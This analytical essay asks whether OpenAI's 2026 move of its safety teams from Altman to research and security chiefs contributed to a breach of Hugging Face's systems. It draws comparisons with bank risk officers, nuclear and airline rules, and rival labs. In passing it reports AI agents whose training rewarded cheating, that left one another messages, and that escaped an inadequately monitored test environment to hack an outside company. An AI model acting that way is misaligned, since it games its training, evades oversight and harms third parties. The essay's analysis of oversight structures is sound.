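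The Hugging Face incident shows why having safety researchers work closely with model training could help. OpenAI's reinforcement learning had rewarded some attempts to cheat, and a safety researcher working on that training run would have had a better chance of noticing this than any chief executive. Safety had been under Chen for only seven weeks when agents began leaving each other messages, so the incident is not a fair test of his approach.

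But two teams can work closely without sharing a boss, and integration doesn't explain why the research chief should also settle their disputes. Holmes himself thought critics of the 2024 change had good reason to be sceptical, partly because it seemed to give Altman more direct power. The complaint in 2024 that Altman had too much control over safety is consistent with the complaint in 2026 that he was giving it up, if critics want a safety team that depends on neither him nor the head of research.

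Greg Brockman made the most developed case for integration from inside OpenAI in his September interview with Stratechery. He described safety, security, alignment and capability as "requirements", each with its own standards, which the company wants to advance together. He argued that OpenAI had always cared about all of them but was now "bringing them together operationally", with teams working closely with one another. He was partly judging his own work, since he had been responsible for security for over five months. He also conceded that OpenAI could possibly have made its big push on security a couple of months earlier, around the time of the breach.

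A reasonable point in favour of Chen and Brockman is that they understand the models better than Altman does, though nobody involved seems to have argued this publicly. Chen runs the research, and Brockman has spent much of his career building the systems it runs on. A manager who can read the results of an experiment is harder to mislead and quicker to see that an objection is serious. But a manager who understands a risk may still have no motive to act on it. Banks don't let traders approve their own limits, even though traders usually understand their trades better than the risk officers do.

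Another argument missing from the public debate is that Altman was too busy to oversee safety well. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees that month, according to *OpenAI*, The Information's chart of the company's leaders (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026). Altman was also closing a $122 billion funding round. A less senior manager who reads test results may be a better overseer than a chief executive who has no time to read them. But ten days after Brockman took over security, he had OpenAI's products to run as well, so that part of the handover solved the shortage of time only briefly.

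Raising money arguably also gives Altman a conflict of interest, though again no one quoted in the coverage makes this argument. He had to convince investors that OpenAI would grow very quickly, and bad news from a safety team would make that harder. This is a good argument against relying on Altman, but a weak one for the handover. He kept the final decision on releases, where the conflict matters most, and gave up regular contact with the people most likely to bring him bad news.

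### What happened at banks

Banks offer the best data on reporting lines because many have a chief risk officer, whose job is to limit dangerous bets, and they all went through the same financial crisis. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares how North American banks organised risk management in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and their profits in 2007 and 2008, adjusting for differences such as size and capital.

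Banks did significantly better if the risk officer reported to the board, and significantly worse if the officer reported to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues suggest this is because a chief executive wants sales and profits to grow, while a risk officer tries to limit the risks taken to achieve that growth. Other measures, such as a special risk committee, mostly made no clear difference.

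If this carries over to AI, OpenAI's arrangement before March was already the wrong one. We can't tell from the results whether the new one is worse, because Aebi and colleagues coded only reporting lines to the board and to the chief executive. The closest match for the safety team's position under Chen would be a risk officer who reported to the head of trading.

The evidence has other weaknesses. The full sample had 372 banks, but the reporting line was known for only about 85, mostly large ones. Careful banks may also have been more likely to choose a reporting line to the board, so the results may reflect their caution rather than the reporting line. Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no statistical method for ruling this out.

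Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tackled the same difficulty with more years of data. They scored 72 large US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets, on the strength and independence of their risk management. They compared the scores with each bank's tail risk, a measure of how badly its shares did on its worst days:

tail risk = −(average return on the worst 5% of trading days in a year)

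In a year of 250 trading days, that means the worst 12 or 13. If a bank's shares lost an average of 6% on those days, its tail risk was 6%.

Banks with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next, even after Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for lasting differences between banks. Further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not fully explain the link.

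Their study also found that banks that had taken the most tail risk during the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management over the following decade. This suggests that a bank's culture can shape both the risks it takes and the power it gives its risk managers, and that a painful loss doesn't easily change either. By that reasoning, OpenAI's reporting lines might reflect how much it values safety, and moving a team would do little by itself.

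Some people in banking were sceptical about reporting lines from the start. In the Risk.net article *Reporting for duty*, Bimal Patel of the governance firm RiskMetrics saw "no compelling evidence" that having the risk officer report to the chief executive would have prevented the failures of the crisis. He thought good communication across the company and the board's ability to monitor management mattered more.

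Putting a senior executive in charge of oversight isn't enough either. Credit Suisse combined the jobs of head of risk and head of compliance into one board-level position (Nicodemus, 2020). Lara Warner, who held it, left in April 2021 after the bank lost an estimated $4.7 billion in the collapse of the hedge fund Archegos. This is a single case, and it differs from OpenAI's because the bank merged two kinds of control, whereas OpenAI put its oversight staff under the person in charge of production.

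Banks are a good comparison for incentives, because in both industries the people who take risks earn more when they take larger ones. They are a weaker comparison for outcomes, because the two bank studies mainly measure losses to the bank and its shareholders, while the worst losses from an AI model could fall on people with no connection to OpenAI. A board that protects shareholders has much less reason to prevent losses to outsiders than losses to shareholders. OpenAI's closest equivalent to a risk officer's reporting line to the board is the Safety and Security Committee, which receives briefings from management but doesn't manage the safety staff.

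### Nuclear plants and airlines

Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and use layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no single human mistake can lead to disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. By contrast, he wrote, OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

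US nuclear regulations allow different organisational structures, but Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal code on energy requires the people who check quality to have enough independence from cost and schedule, and direct access to whatever level of management they need. Chen's position fits this badly because he is responsible for the schedule, and Altman's position fitted it badly too.

US federal rules require each airline to name an accountable executive who controls its operations, money and staff. The executive may appoint others to run the safety programme, and they must report back regularly, but the executive remains responsible for the results. Under a similar rule, Altman could have delegated the daily management of safety, but he would still have had to receive regular reports from the people doing it. OpenAI has not published any such arrangement between him and the safety team.

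No one has measured the effect of either rule, because regulators apply each one to every company at once, which leaves no comparison group. A deeper difference between the industries is that nobody understands a large language model as well as engineers in high-reliability fields understand their systems. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* explains that those engineers know exactly what a system should do, which conditions it will face and how its parts produce the result. Even if OpenAI made its inspectors as independent as a nuclear plant's, it couldn't give them the same kind of proof to inspect.

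### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's main competitors have also put scientists in charge of safety decisions. In October 2024 Anthropic made its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its policy on catastrophic risks. Under the policy it published that month, both he and the chief executive had to approve the release of a model that raised such risks. In April 2025 Google DeepMind described two internal councils. Its chief operating officer and its head of responsibility chaired one. Its chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg, led the other, which dealt with extreme risks from very capable systems. Both companies may have changed these roles since.

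Chen's combination of research and safety is therefore not unusual. More importantly, Anthropic's policy gave a named person other than the chief executive a say in the decision, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. But that person, Kaplan, was hardly independent, since he was a co-founder and senior scientist with his own stake in Anthropic's success.

The results don't clearly favour one structure. The European Commission has questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about hacks by their agents. Each company has its own models, tests and disclosure standards, so comparing incident counts wouldn't be fair.

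### Would Altman have prevented the Hugging Face incident?

Blaming the handover for the breach requires finding a step that would have gone differently if the teams had still reported to Altman. The judgements in this table are inferences from OpenAI's account.

| What went wrong | Could Altman's direct oversight have changed it? |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded some attempts to cheat | Very unlikely, because only people close to the training would have seen it |
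| OpenAI ran the hacking tests without adequate monitoring | Possibly, if he had put monitoring ahead of the schedule |
| The test environment had a route to the internet | Unlikely, unless someone had told him about the weakness |
| News of the agents' activity in May didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage | Perhaps slightly, because safety and security staff would each have been one step closer to him |
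| Staff restarted the tests after the outage | Possibly, if they had needed his permission |

Monitoring is the most promising candidate, and there is some evidence about how OpenAI's leaders treated it. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times investigation, which reports that two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

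The passage doesn't date the emails or name the executives. If the employees wrote before 24 March, Altman's direct oversight didn't get them a better answer. If they wrote afterwards, the extra layer of management didn't stop their warning from reaching the top of the company. In both cases the executives heard the concern and chose speed. If Altman was not among them, he might have chosen differently, but nothing known about his time overseeing safety suggests so.

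The handover could have made it harder for safety and security to coordinate. Altman remained the first manager the two teams had in common, but after March a problem involving both had to pass through Chen or Brockman before it reached him. Problems between safety and research, however, no longer had to go beyond Chen. OpenAI's account mentions only "an internal team" that saw the agents' activity in May, so it is impossible to tell which of these effects mattered.

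OpenAI also began work on a more secure test environment in the first quarter, when Altman managed the teams for all but the last week. The change of managers might have slowed that project or separated it from the people running the tests, but nobody has reported that it did.

Meanwhile the models were improving quickly. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems 109 days after the memo. At the rate the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete would have grown by about 70% in that time. A test environment that was good enough in March could easily have failed in July, whoever was in charge. Robinson similarly wrote that the scale of OpenAI's failures "is growing as systems get more capable".

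### Would the safety leaders have stayed?

The handover is more clearly linked to Johannes Heidecke's departure than to the breach. Chen could put the safety teams under Glaese in July because Altman had given him those teams in March. Without the handover, Altman would have had to make that change himself, and Heidecke would probably still have reported to Altman. The timing of Heidecke's exit makes a connection plausible, but he hasn't said why he left.

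The link is weak for the others. OpenAI had closed Joshua Achiam's Mission Alignment team in February, while Altman was still in charge of safety. Robinson's published complaints were about the pace of launches and the company's culture. Meyer reports that around half of the safety staff had already left within a few months by August 2024. The faster pace that Chen described in July is another possible cause, since it could have worn people out under any manager.

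Nobody can observe how 2026 would have gone at OpenAI if Altman had kept his old role, and a single incident is weak evidence of whether the handover mattered. Suppose somebody thought in March that the handover was equally likely to make OpenAI noticeably less safe or to make no difference, and put the chance of a serious incident by July at 40% in the first case and 30% in the second. These numbers are invented, but the gap between them is generous for so short a period. After the breach, their probability that the handover had made OpenAI less safe would rise from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 57%.

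Internal records would be much more informative than another incident. OpenAI could compare the periods before and after March by how often safety staff asked for more time, how often they got it, and how many of their disputes with researchers reached Altman. The assessors now working inside the company could ask for those figures, if their agreements allow it.
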